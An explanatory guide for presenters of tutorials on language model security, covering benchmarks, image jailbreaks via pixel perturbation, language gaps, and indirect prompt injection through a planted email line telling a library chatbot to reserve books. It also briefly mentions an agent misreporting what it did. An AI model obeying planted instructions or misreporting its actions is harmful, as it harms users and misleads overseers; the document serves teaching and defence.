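Researchers have not agreed on how to define harm or the attacker's limits, automatic search no longer reliably finds the worst cases, and no test dependably measures harm or usefulness. A researcher defending an image classifier could test it with PGD, a strong attack that takes little compute, while someone defending a chatbot may have to hire people to attack it. Each difficulty makes the next one worse, since researchers can't search well for a failure they haven't defined.

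Fang and colleagues offer a partial answer. They treat attack success rate (ASR) as the joint result of the dataset, the model, the judge and the protocol (the rules for running the test). Researchers who hold these fixed can still compare results. They rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them on ten models, with AdvBench as the dataset and GPT-4o as the judge. To keep the tests current, they use language models to turn new papers into working test modules, which takes an average of 28 minutes per attack.

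They first ran each attack in the setting of its original paper. The new success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This is encouraging, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. For example, if one attack's success rate were ten points too high and another's 9.5 points too low, the average error would be only 0.25 points. The slides include closer checks on a few of the attacks.

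The comparison is more convincing for one attack across several models than between attacks, because each attack keeps the settings from its own paper and some get many more tries than others. A shared judge may also make different errors on different models, as Chouldechova and colleagues showed. The project doesn't yet test defences.

One of its results supports both sides. GPT-5.1's ASR averaged 29.5% over the 30 attacks but ranged from 0% to 94% for individual attacks. The average is a reasonable way to track whether models are improving against known attacks, but a real attacker doesn't pick one of the 30 at random. Rando and colleagues make the same distinction when they accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average but doubt that the worst case has improved much.

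A fixed benchmark can show that one model handles known attacks better than another, or that an update has brought back an old fault, but it can't show that a defence will hold. Adaptive tests use a different attack on each defence, so their results may not be comparable across defences, as Nasr and colleagues warn about their own figures. Researchers who propose a defence should report results from both kinds of test without averaging them.

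### A checklist for a result on a slide

Suppose a slide reads "Our defence cuts attack success from 60% to 2%". An attendee can judge the claim by asking the presenter these questions:

1. **What were the requests?** Ask how many there were and read a few. With 50 requests, the 2% is a single success.
2. **How many tries did each request get?** Both figures need the same number. Ask for the plain request's success rate with that number of tries as well.
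3. **Who or what was the judge?** Ask how many replies people checked, and for the false alarms and misses on the defended and undefended models separately.
4. **Is the judge also part of the defence?** If so, ask for a result from an independent judge.
5. **What was under attack, and when?** The answer should name the exact model or system and, for a commercial one, the date.
6. **Did the attacker know how the defence works?** If the attacks came from an old list, the 2% applies only to that list.
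7. **How hard did the attacker try?** Look for the number of queries or the computing time, and for signs that the attack was still improving when it stopped.
8. **What happens to harmless requests?** Ask for the over-refusal rate on requests that resemble attacks and on ordinary ones, and for the extra cost per reply.
9. **What does the presenter conclude?** "Better than the previous defence on this benchmark" needs a fair comparison. "Safe to deploy" needs a low absolute rate against adaptive attacks on the whole system.

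## Covering other languages, images, tools and agents

A claim that a system is safe to deploy covers the whole system, and by 2025 many systems did much more than answer typed English prompts. They accepted photographs, replied in many languages, read web pages and acted on what they found. Tutorials expanded to cover these abilities. Fu and colleagues allotted 25 minutes to images in 2024, and the ACL 2025 schedule includes 25 minutes on other languages. Several tutorials in 2026 cover *agents*, language models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a browser or a mailbox.

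A three-hour session can't cover all of this, so a presenter can choose topics by asking what each one changes. Images change how an attacker searches, but an audience that has followed projected gradient descent (PGD) needs only one more slide on them. Other languages mostly change which requests safety training has covered. Tools need their own part of the session because they change who the attacker is, who the victim is and what counts as harm.

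### Images and the return of the budget

Fu and colleagues introduce image attacks with the question "How to make the object in the image?" The text is harmless and only the picture shows what the object is, so a filter that reads only text finds nothing to block. At the library, a reader could upload the gardener's portrait from a book cover and ask whether this person did it. A filter that searches the text for the names of fictional murderers would find none.

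Their explanation is that adding picture input greatly widens the range of inputs a model can receive, while safety training uses text datasets and changes only the language model. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, with pictures in place of unusual encodings. The slide supports the argument with a diagram, not a measurement, and describes the models of 2024. Developers can include pictures in safety training, so a presenter who borrows the slide should first check whether it still applies to a current model.

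These slides also reuse the panda image, altered so that image classifiers label it a weapon. An attack like this can again use a perturbation budget, because the input consists of pixels instead of tokens. One part of the model turns the pixel values into embeddings, which the language model processes together with the text embeddings. An attacker with the weights can therefore follow the gradient from the reply back to each pixel.

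The objective can stay the same as GCG's. If $G$ is the request, $T_1,\dots,T_m$ the opening the attacker wants and $x$ the original picture, the search looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p\left(T_i \mid G,\ x+\delta,\ T_1,\dots,T_{i-1}\right)$$

Taking the logarithm turns GCG's product into a sum without changing where the maximum is. The attacker now varies $\delta$, a small change to the picture, instead of a string of tokens, and can use PGD to search for $\delta$.

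The example with four tokens shows how much easier this is. A small step along the gradient moved the embedding from $(1,\ 1)$ to $(1.2,\ 1.15)$, but the nearest token was still "the", so the token did not change. If an image supplied the embedding, $(1.2,\ 1.15)$ would be a valid input. The estimated gain in log-probability is $0.2\times0.4+0.15\times0.3=0.125$, which raises the probability of "good" from 0.20 to about 0.23. Ten such steps would raise it to about 0.70 if the gradient stayed the same. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it doesn't need to re-check a shortlist of candidates.

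A budget that limits pixel changes describes some real attackers better than others. Someone who uploads a picture to a chatbot can use any picture, so the limit is only a convenience for researchers. A small budget fairly describes a seller who posts a doctored photograph of a bicycle on a marketplace where shopping assistants read the listings, because human moderators also see the photograph and it has to look ordinary to them.

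Adversarial training also becomes practical again, since PGD can handle the inner maximization, but it would protect only against small pixel changes. Banerjee and colleagues list typography and icons among the ways around safety training. A photograph of a written sentence is far outside any pixel budget, and an attacker can make one without computing gradients. A tester should therefore compare refusal rates for the same request sent as typed text, as a picture of text, and split between a picture and a typed question.

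The reasoning about pixels also applies to audio, which Li and colleagues' tutorial covers, because a sound recording is a long list of numbers that an attacker can change slightly.

### Languages and uneven safety training

Banerjee and colleagues made languages a main theme of their tutorial and included *code-mixing*, bilingual people's habit of using two languages in one sentence.

Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalisation suggests that safety should vary between languages, because pretraining covers many more languages than safety training does. A model gives a useful harmful reply only if it understands the request and fails to refuse it, so the least familiar language isn't necessarily the most dangerous. Some invented figures show how these two conditions combine.

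| Language | Model understands the request | Model fails to refuse a request it understands | Useful harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Medium-sized language | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Small language | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Small language, after the model learns it better | 90% | 50% | 45% |

In the small language, the model avoided harmful replies mostly because it understood the language poorly. If a developer improves its comprehension without adding safety training in that language, the share of harmful replies triples.

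*Hack the Agent* (Ivanov, 2026), a two-hour tutorial proposed for the Bulgarian conference CLIB, claims that models trained mainly on English are measurably less resilient in languages such as Bulgarian, Greek and Polish, and that attackers already switch languages to evade detection. Both claims are plausible, but the proposal includes no measurements, and Ivanov founded a company that develops security monitoring for agents. A presenter should find supporting figures before repeating either claim.

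To get reliable figures, testers need the same requests in every language, and people have to check the translations, because a mistranslated request may no longer be harmful. A judge that works well in English may miss harmful replies in Bulgarian and make the model look safer in that language than it is, so Bulgarian speakers have to check a sample. The test also needs harmless requests in each language, since a filter that handles a language poorly may block nearly everything written in it.

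Averaging attack success rates over languages hides the highest rate, which matters most to an attacker. If attacks succeed 2% of the time in each of nine languages and 45% of the time in a tenth, the average is 6.3%, but an attacker who speaks the tenth language or has a translation program can succeed 45% of the time.

In a tutorial for a general audience, other languages belong in the part on measurement, as extra rows in a table of results. Ivanov emphasizes them more, which suits CLIB because its attendees work on the languages he names and could build the classifiers these languages lack.

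### Data that acts as an instruction

Suppose the library gives its chatbot access to the staff mailbox and lets it reserve books. A librarian asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One of them, from a Mr Plum, asks about opening hours and ends with a line telling any assistant that reads it to reserve every copy of a new detective novel for him. An attack then unfolds like this:

1. The software places the library's standing instructions and the librarian's request in the model's input.
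2. The model calls the mail tool, and the software adds the messages to the same input.
3. The model predicts what should come next from this one sequence of tokens, in which nothing reliably separates Mr Plum's line from the librarian's request.
4. The model writes a call to the reservation tool, and the software carries it out.

Indirect prompt injection gets its name because the attacker never uses the chat window. University courses taught it early. *Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Vakanski, 2024) paired the paper that introduced GCG with Greshake's 2023 paper on indirect injection. In a jailbreak such as GCG, the user is the attacker, whereas the victim of indirect injection is a user who did nothing wrong.

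As with the airline's free ticket, a filter for harmful content would miss this attack. A filter for instructions would not work well either, because whether the chatbot should follow an instruction in a message depends on its task. Suppose another reader writes "please renew my loan". If the librarian asked for a summary, the chatbot should only report this request, but if the librarian asked it to deal with renewals, it should renew the loan. Ivanov proposes treating prompt injection detection as text classification, which can help, but a classifier that sees the message without the librarian's request doesn't have enough information to decide whether the chatbot should act on the message.

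Ivanov's proposal also includes a real case, EchoLeak, in which hidden text in an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak sensitive data. The recipient didn't have to click on anything.

### Ranking instructions and limiting tools

An *instruction hierarchy* ranks the sources of text that reach a model, usually with the operator first, the user second, and web pages, messages and other tool results last. Developers train the model on examples in which a lower-ranked source conflicts with a higher one, and reward replies that follow the ranking. The ACL 2025 schedule lists instruction hierarchies in its block on alignment attacks.

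| Source | Instruction | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Library (operator) | Never reveal an ending | Follow it |
| Librarian (user) | Write the summary in French | Follow it, since nothing ranked higher conflicts |
| Librarian (user) | Include the ending of the new novel | Refuse, because the library ranks higher |
| Message in the mailbox | Reserve every copy | Mention it in the summary and reserve nothing |

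A model learns this ranking the same way it learns to refuse, so attackers can search for wordings that get around it. They can reuse the search methods for jailbreaks by making a tool call the goal instead of a harmful reply. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated published defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks. The hierarchy also doesn't protect against false information. If Mr Plum falsely writes that the library will close on Friday, the summary may repeat it as fact. Delegation complicates the ranking too. When the librarian says "do what head office asks in its message", a low-ranked message gains some of her authority, and the model has to decide how much.

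The alternative is to assume the model will sometimes follow instructions in the wrong text, and to limit the damage. Under the *principle of least privilege*, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. The library's software could let the chatbot read mail to summarise it, but withhold the reservation tool until the librarian asks for a reservation. Mr Plum's line might then spoil the summary, but it couldn't make the chatbot reserve a book. Ivanov covers a research design called CaMeL that applies this kind of control to agents.

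He also covers Meta's "Rule of Two", which lets an agent have two of three things: untrusted inputs, access to private data, and external communications. A chatbot that reads strangers' email, looks up borrowers' records and sends replies has all three, so the library would have to take one away or put a person in charge of it. "External communications" has to be read broadly enough to include actions such as reservations, or the rule would not cover Mr Plum's case.

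These limits can make an agent less useful. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, acknowledges that securing agents can reduce usability and add friction for users. A presenter can illustrate this trade-off by asking the audience which of the three powers they would remove from their own mail assistant.

### From harmful words to harmful actions

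The 2025 ICML tutorial emphasises robots and agents. According to its abstract, attackers first used jailbreaks to get harmful information, but later sought other outcomes, such as making an agent violate its user's privacy or a robot do something dangerous. The abstract also lists self-replication and power-seeking as possible worst cases for future attacks.

Reading an agent's replies is not enough to judge what it did. An agent may write "I can't reserve those books" after reserving them, or report a reservation it never made. The tester has to check the reservation database, as the bicycle shop's threat model already required for vouchers. With a robot, the same command can be safe or dangerous depending on what is nearby. "Move the trolley forward two metres" is safe in an empty aisle but dangerous if a child is standing there, and a transcript of the words won't show whether one was.

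The timing of a defence also matters more for agents. A chatbot's filter can inspect a finished reply and block it before anyone reads it. But a check at the end of an agent's task is too late to stop an email the agent has already sent, so the check has to run before each action with consequences.

### ACL's slides on agents

ACL's 2025 agent slides focus on why a safe language model does not necessarily make a safe agent. This is partly because safeguards designed for content don't cover tool use, and because an agent can split a task into steps or combine tools in ways that create new risks. For example, a mail tool and a records tool may each be safe alone, but an agent can use them together to send a borrower's history to a stranger. An agent with ten tools has 90 ordered pairs of different tools and 720 ordered triples, so testing each tool once covers very little.

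The slides then cover agents that use tools, write code and browse the web, with a test environment for most of them. ToolEmu, for example, simulates the tools an agent uses. Simulation is necessary because the failures on the slides, which include losing money from a bank account, deleting files and leaking private information, would do real harm outside a test. The presenters point out that well-meaning users can trigger these failures as well as malicious ones, so a test with only attackers would miss some of them.

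About half of the slides concern a different topic, the use of several models to make one another safer. The most interesting example for this audience is Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker writes a prompt $x$, the defender writes a reply $y$ without seeing the attacker's reasoning, and a verifier gives the exchange a safety score $r(x,y)$. Training aims at

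$$\min_{x\,\sim\,\pi_{\text{attacker}}}\;\max_{y\,\sim\,\pi_{\text{defender}}}\; r(x,y)$$

where the two $\pi$s are the attacker's and defender's ways of writing. This is very close to the min-max objective from the image-classifier tutorials. The signs have changed because the defender now raises a score instead of lowering a loss. There is still no set of permitted changes, however, so the attacker is only as strong as the model playing it, and success against that attacker says little about the worst case.

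According to the Self-RedTeam slides, the trained defender refuses harmful requests more reliably, with little increase in over-refusal. The attacker also finds more varied attacks than one trained against a fixed defender. These results are for a model that answers questions. The slides don't show an agent with tools resisting attacks, which an attendee could easily miss because the presentation is titled "Agent Safety".

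### Agents in the 2026 programmes

Research on agent security grew quickly enough in 2026 to need its own surveys. In February, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed attacks, defences and evaluation methods. In June, an event at Stanford (2026) had separate sessions on prompt injection and on securing agents, including a keynote by Johann Rehberger about exploiting agents that write code or operate computers.

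Stored memory is one of the newer concerns. The Frontier Model Forum brief lists memory management, tool authorisation and delegation between agents as design choices that can contain an attack or make it worse. A test that starts every task with an empty memory would miss the unsafe replies that *Remembering More, Risking More* traced to stored memories. If the library's chatbot saved Mr Plum's line as a note on Monday, it might reserve his books on Thursday, even though the mailbox held no suspicious message that day.

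Most of the 2026 tutorials on agent security took place outside the main NLP conferences. For *Words As Weapons*, a hands-on tutorial at the FLAIRS conference, Reddy (2026) planned three scenarios, each with an attack and a defence. Attendees were to manipulate a database through direct and indirect injection, reproduce a data leak in the style of EchoLeak, and study how someone might copy an image generator. The database exercise is especially good for teaching because anyone can check whether a record has changed. The image generator scenario has little to do with the other two, and a second defence against injection would probably have been a better use of the time.

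Tutorials on building agents at the main NLP conferences don't seem to cover attacks. The abstract of an ACL 2026 tutorial on multi-agent systems discusses coordination, efficiency and applications but not security. EACL's tutorial on models that handle text and images includes agents that operate software, and its abstract mentions responsible deployment but not attacks. This leaves room for a tutorial proposal on agent security.

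### Thin coverage and borrowed results

Widening a tutorial can leave too little time for each topic. Ivanov's 30 minutes on vulnerabilities include two kinds of prompt injection, three case studies, a list of ten risks from the security organisation OWASP, and the language gap. That is under two minutes per item, although the demonstrations and exercise that follow give some of them more time. IJCAI (2026) scheduled an even broader tutorial in August, with one speaker covering the safety and security of language models, agents and robots, along with principles of responsible AI, in a single session. An overview like this can help newcomers decide what to study, but it is unlikely to teach them how to test a robot.

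A narrower session can follow one planted sentence through a whole system. With Mr Plum's line as the only example, a presenter can explain the mixing of data and instructions, the instruction hierarchy, least privilege and the need to check the database. Covering images then takes one more minute, because he could have put the same line in a photograph.

The other danger is to present results for chat models as if they applied to agents. SmoothLLM, for example, works best against GCG's fragile strings, but Mr Plum's line is ordinary English. The vote also needs redesigning. A chatbot can write eleven replies and discard ten, but an agent must not send eleven emails, so the vote must be on proposed actions, before the software carries any of them out.

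A test of an agent should measure both whether the attack works and whether the agent still does its job. Suppose the library runs 100 mail tasks (an invented figure), once with an ordinary mailbox and once with Mr Plum's line added.

| Defence | Tasks completed, ordinary mailbox | Tasks completed, line added | Runs in which the agent reserved the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 | 35 |
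| Filter for harmful content | 92 | 88 | 35 |
| Training on an instruction hierarchy | 90 | 88 | 6 |
| No reservations while reading mail | 80 | 79 | 0 |

The filter might have had the best score on a jailbreak benchmark, but it does nothing here because the line isn't harmful. Blocking reservations stops the attack completely, but it also prevents 12 tasks in which the librarian wanted the chatbot to reserve something. The hierarchy allows nearly all the tasks but lets six attacks through, and that number could rise once Mr Plum tries other wordings.

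## Running demonstrations, disclosing findings and keeping material current

The library's mail test would make a good live demonstration, but how much an audience can follow depends on what they already know. Chen and colleagues expected about 300 people at NAACL 2024 and required no specific background, though they wrote in their proposal that attendees would ideally know basic deep learning, earlier language models such as BERT, and services such as ChatGPT. They planned to spend the first 20 minutes on real applications with security problems and the technical challenges behind them. Their outline includes no time for explaining how a language model works.

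### The first half hour

The ten minutes that the 180-minute plan gives to the panda, PGD and the min-max objective would lose much of an audience like NAACL's. A better use of the first half hour is:

- **0:00–0:10.** The basic terms, on the library's chatbot, as before.
- **0:10–0:20.** How a model writes. It splits text into tokens, gives every possible next token a probability, picks one and repeats. A presenter can show this with "The murderer is the" and three possible next words.
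- **0:20–0:30.** The bicycle shop's threat model, which needs no mathematics.

The block on attacks can then start with the three-input classifier, since it requires only multiplication and addition. The min-max formula can go on the reading list.

A presenter who has both versions ready can choose between them by asking for a show of hands at the start ("Who has trained a neural network?"). In a large room, typed questions also help, because beginners may not want to stand up and ask what a token is. Fu and colleagues took questions through an online tool at ACL 2024.

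### Slides, walkthroughs and notebooks

According to its abstract, the ICML 2025 tutorial would include a code walkthrough, in which the presenter explains the code while the audience watches. The 2024 NAACL and ACL tutorials relied on slides.

The image-classifier tutorials were more interactive. Mądry and Kolter published the notes for their 2018 tutorial as *notebooks*, documents that combine explanations with code readers can run and change. Anyone could alter the perturbation budget and see whether the classifier still labelled the pig as an airliner. This worked well because the result was harmless and easy to check by eye.

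The XLab AI Security Guide is a free online course from the University of Chicago on language model security. Its pages explain papers, often with a notebook that reproduces the main result on a small scale. The course starts with attacks on image models, then covers jailbreaks, defences and tampering with a model's weights. In one exercise, students work out why a defence that obscures gradients fails.

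A conference audience has less time to set up software than a student at home, who can spend an evening on it. If one laptop in ten has a software problem in a room of 300, and each takes five minutes to fix, three presenters would need 50 minutes to help everyone. In a large tutorial, it is therefore better to run the notebook on the presenter's machine and give attendees a copy to take home. The presenter should also save the output beforehand in case the live run fails.

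### A safe exercise

The exercise below uses AutoPrompt's gradient-guided token search to make a small model predict the word "piano".

| Part | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The smallest GPT-2, from 2019, with 124 million weights | It runs on a laptop and has no safety training to break |
| Text | Five trigger tokens, then "On Saturday my neighbour bought a" | The sentence has many plausible endings |
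| Target | "piano" as the next word | It is harmless and easy to check |
| Rule | The trigger may not contain "piano" in any spelling | Otherwise the search may just repeat the word |
| Compute limit | 20 steps, with ten candidates re-checked at each | This takes 220 forward passes and 20 backward passes |
| Comparison | 260 random swaps, kept only if they help | This takes about as much computing, since a backward pass costs roughly two forward ones |

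The presenter should check beforehand that "piano" is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. The search keeps a swap only when it raises the probability of "piano", so if an attendee's graph dips, the code has a bug. The guided search should usually reach a higher final probability than the random one, and at some steps a lower-ranked candidate should give a higher probability than the one with the best estimate. How far the probability rises depends on the starting tokens, so the presenter should run the search from ten different starting points in advance and put the lowest and highest final probabilities on the slide for attendees to compare with their own results.

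This is less dramatic than jailbreaking a famous chatbot live, but attendees see every step of the search and don't leave with a working attack prompt.

### Whether to show real attacks

The 2024 and 2025 tutorials handled dangerous material differently. Fu and colleagues put a one-line warning on their title slide, "Content Warning: For Research Purpose Only", and showed an attack string a few slides later. Chen and colleagues relied on the ethics statement in their proposal, where they promised to focus on defence. The slides of *LLM Security* open without a warning, then show full-length prompts for eliciting false claims about vaccines and a worked example of a multi-turn attack about encouraging suicide.

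Presenters have good reasons to show real attacks. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that computer security has largely rejected secrecy as a defence, because secrets are hard to keep and create false confidence. Attackers will find time to rebuild an attack from a description, while defenders are busy with other work and benefit from having the code. Real prompts also correct the common misconception that attacks always look like gibberish. Someone who has seen only GCG's output may install a gibberish filter and feel safe, even though many attacks look like ordinary English.

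The first argument against openness is that attackers act quickly. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 industry report that attackers used more than half of widely exploited software vulnerabilities within a day of their disclosure. The argument for openness is also mainly that it helps people who can fix something. Few people in an audience of 300 with no required background can do so, and the slides stay online for anyone to copy. Some attendees may also have personal reasons for not wanting to read about suicide without warning.

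The case against showing complete prompts is stronger for a tutorial, because the presenter can get most of the benefit without them. A real transcript in which a chatbot gives away an airline ticket shows how ordinary a successful attack can look. If the point depends on a harmful request, the presenter can describe the prompt's structure and leave out the wording. Researchers building a filter can ask for the full set of prompts afterwards.

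A focus on defence doesn't rule out misuse either. Lent and colleagues found several papers on defences that claimed little or no risk of misuse, but another acknowledged that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) includes presentations in its definition of "works", so presenters at ACL conferences also have rules to follow. Harmful material, which includes misinformation and accounts of trauma, must be legal in the United States, relevant, and helpful to the explanation. Presenters must also follow published guidelines for handling such text, give a warning first, and give people enough opportunity to avoid the material. A line on the title slide is a warning, but it doesn't include the content or timing of the material. A presenter can give both by saying, for example, "The next three minutes include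 insults about religion; we return to the mathematics at 11:20."

Audience questions need preparation too. Fang and colleagues advise on a backup slide that answers should cover how to measure safety, not how to run a jailbreak. That is a good rule for a tutorial, although on an earlier slide they name the attacks that worked best against GPT-5.1.

### Disclosing a new attack

If a presenter's own research includes an unpublished attack, the developers of the affected model should hear about it before the audience does. *LLM Security* describes the usual process, which security specialists call *co-ordinated disclosure*. The researcher notifies the developers, gives them a fixed time to respond (commonly 30 to 90 days), and then publishes the details and receives credit.

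Notice periods vary. Suppose a researcher finds a new way to get vouchers from the bicycle shop's chatbot and reports it on 1 March.

| Rule or advice | Notice | Publication date |
|---|---|---|
| ACL's minimum | 30 days | 31 March |
| CERT/CC, a US centre that co-ordinates such reports | 45 days | 15 April |
| Lent and colleagues' advice | 60–90 days | 30 April to 30 May |
| Zero Day Initiative, which handles reports to software vendors | 120 days | 29 June |

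Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the 45-day disclosure deadline normally applies even if no fix exists. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* allows extensions to its 120-day deadline only in rare cases.

The *LLM Security* slide adds that ACL venues have required disclosure since April 2025. The rule took effect on 25 April, according to the policy, which Derczynski, one of the tutorial's presenters, helped to write. The slide leaves out some important limits. The rule covers only a specific, previously unpublished adversarial technique that elicits a harm. It does not cover a model that behaves badly without such a technique, or works published before the rule took effect. Authors must try to contact the developers at least 30 days before first publication, and this period can overlap with peer review. They must also record whom they contacted, how and when, and any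 response.

Most tutorials survey published attacks, so the rule requires nothing new of their presenters. It matters more for live demonstrations. If a volunteer finds a new jailbreak for a commercial chatbot on the big screen, 300 people learn about it before anyone has notified the developer. Brau and Mura avoid this problem by using a made-up airline. The 30 days end when the weakness first becomes public anywhere, so a presenter who posts slides a week before the tutorial has to notify the developers a week sooner.

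Presenters can't assume that older attacks went through co-ordinated disclosure. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on NLP security from 2019 to 2024 and found that none reported it and 41 didn't discuss ethics at all. Many of the papers attacked old or self-trained models, which partly explains the lack of disclosure, but those that used newer commercial models didn't mention it either.

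Disclosure is also harder for language models than for ordinary software. A developer can rarely fix a model by changing a line of code, and retraining may cost too much. With open models, it may be unclear who is responsible, and fixes don't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Lent and colleagues suggest opening an issue on the platform that hosts the model or emailing its creators. If an attack works on ten companies' models, researchers need to have ten separate conversations, which they can't easily automate.

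News of an attack often spreads before formal disclosure. According to *LLM Security*, a new attack tends to reach social media within a week, preprints after one to three months, and peer-reviewed papers after 100 to 400 days or more. A notice period achieves little once an attack is on social media, but a formal report still gives the developer a careful description of the problem.

### How quickly the material ages

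The same timeline means that a tutorial based on peer-reviewed papers is usually several months behind. ICML's 2025 abstract names OpenAI's o-series and Anthropic's Claude 3 models as showing "significant robustness" against a variety of jailbreaks. A year later, Fang and colleagues were testing GPT-5.1. An attendee in 2026 learns very little from the 2025 abstract's sentence about the models they are likely to use.

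The literature also grows quickly. Fang and colleagues cite a curated collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024, or about ten a month counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. At that rate, about 50 more would appear between a June proposal and a November tutorial. The real number is probably higher, because a curated collection leaves papers out.

Presenters can save work by separating the slides that need yearly revision from those that don't.

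| Subject | Slides that last | Slides to rewrite each year |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The six questions and a worked example | Companies' usage policies |
| Attacks | Token search and the rewriting loop | The map of current attacks |
| Defences | The arithmetic of SmoothLLM's vote | Comparisons of filters |
| Measurement | Repeated tries and judge errors | Success rates, leaderboards and recommended judges |
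| Agents | How instructions and data mix in one input | Products, incidents and test environments |
| Ethics | The steps of disclosure | Conference rules and notice periods |

The last row is easy to forget. ACL's executive approved versions of its ethics policy four times between June 2024 and September 2025.

Any slide that gives a percentage or names a commercial model should carry a date. Some old results are still worth teaching if they are dated. GPT-4's failures in 2023, for instance, illustrate competing objectives, though nobody should use them to judge a current model. The piano exercise goes out of date slowly because GPT-2's weights don't change, but the software it depends on does, so the notebook should specify the versions it needs.

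### What the public can still find

Chen and colleagues promised to put all their materials on an open website before the tutorial, and Fu and colleagues' opening slides link to a site with every set of slides and the reading lists. Other sites are less complete. In January 2026, six months after the ACL 2025 tutorial, ACL's website for it still had "To be added" under the reading list and described the schedule as tentative. It gave the date as Sunday 7 July, but 7 July 2025 was a Monday. The suggested citation still had the website template's label, which was for a 2021 paper on another subject. The site does have the slides.

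The only text on the ICML 2025 tutorial's website is a title, the presenters' names and a two-sentence abstract, so another instructor can't tell from the page which algorithms the code walkthrough covered or how long it took.

Presenters can prevent most of these problems in an hour on the day after the tutorial. They should post the final slides with a date, the actual timetable, the notebook with its saved output, and a note of anything they skipped. If the talk included harmful examples, the public copy can leave them out, since someone who opens the file at slide 40 won't have heard a warning given in the room.
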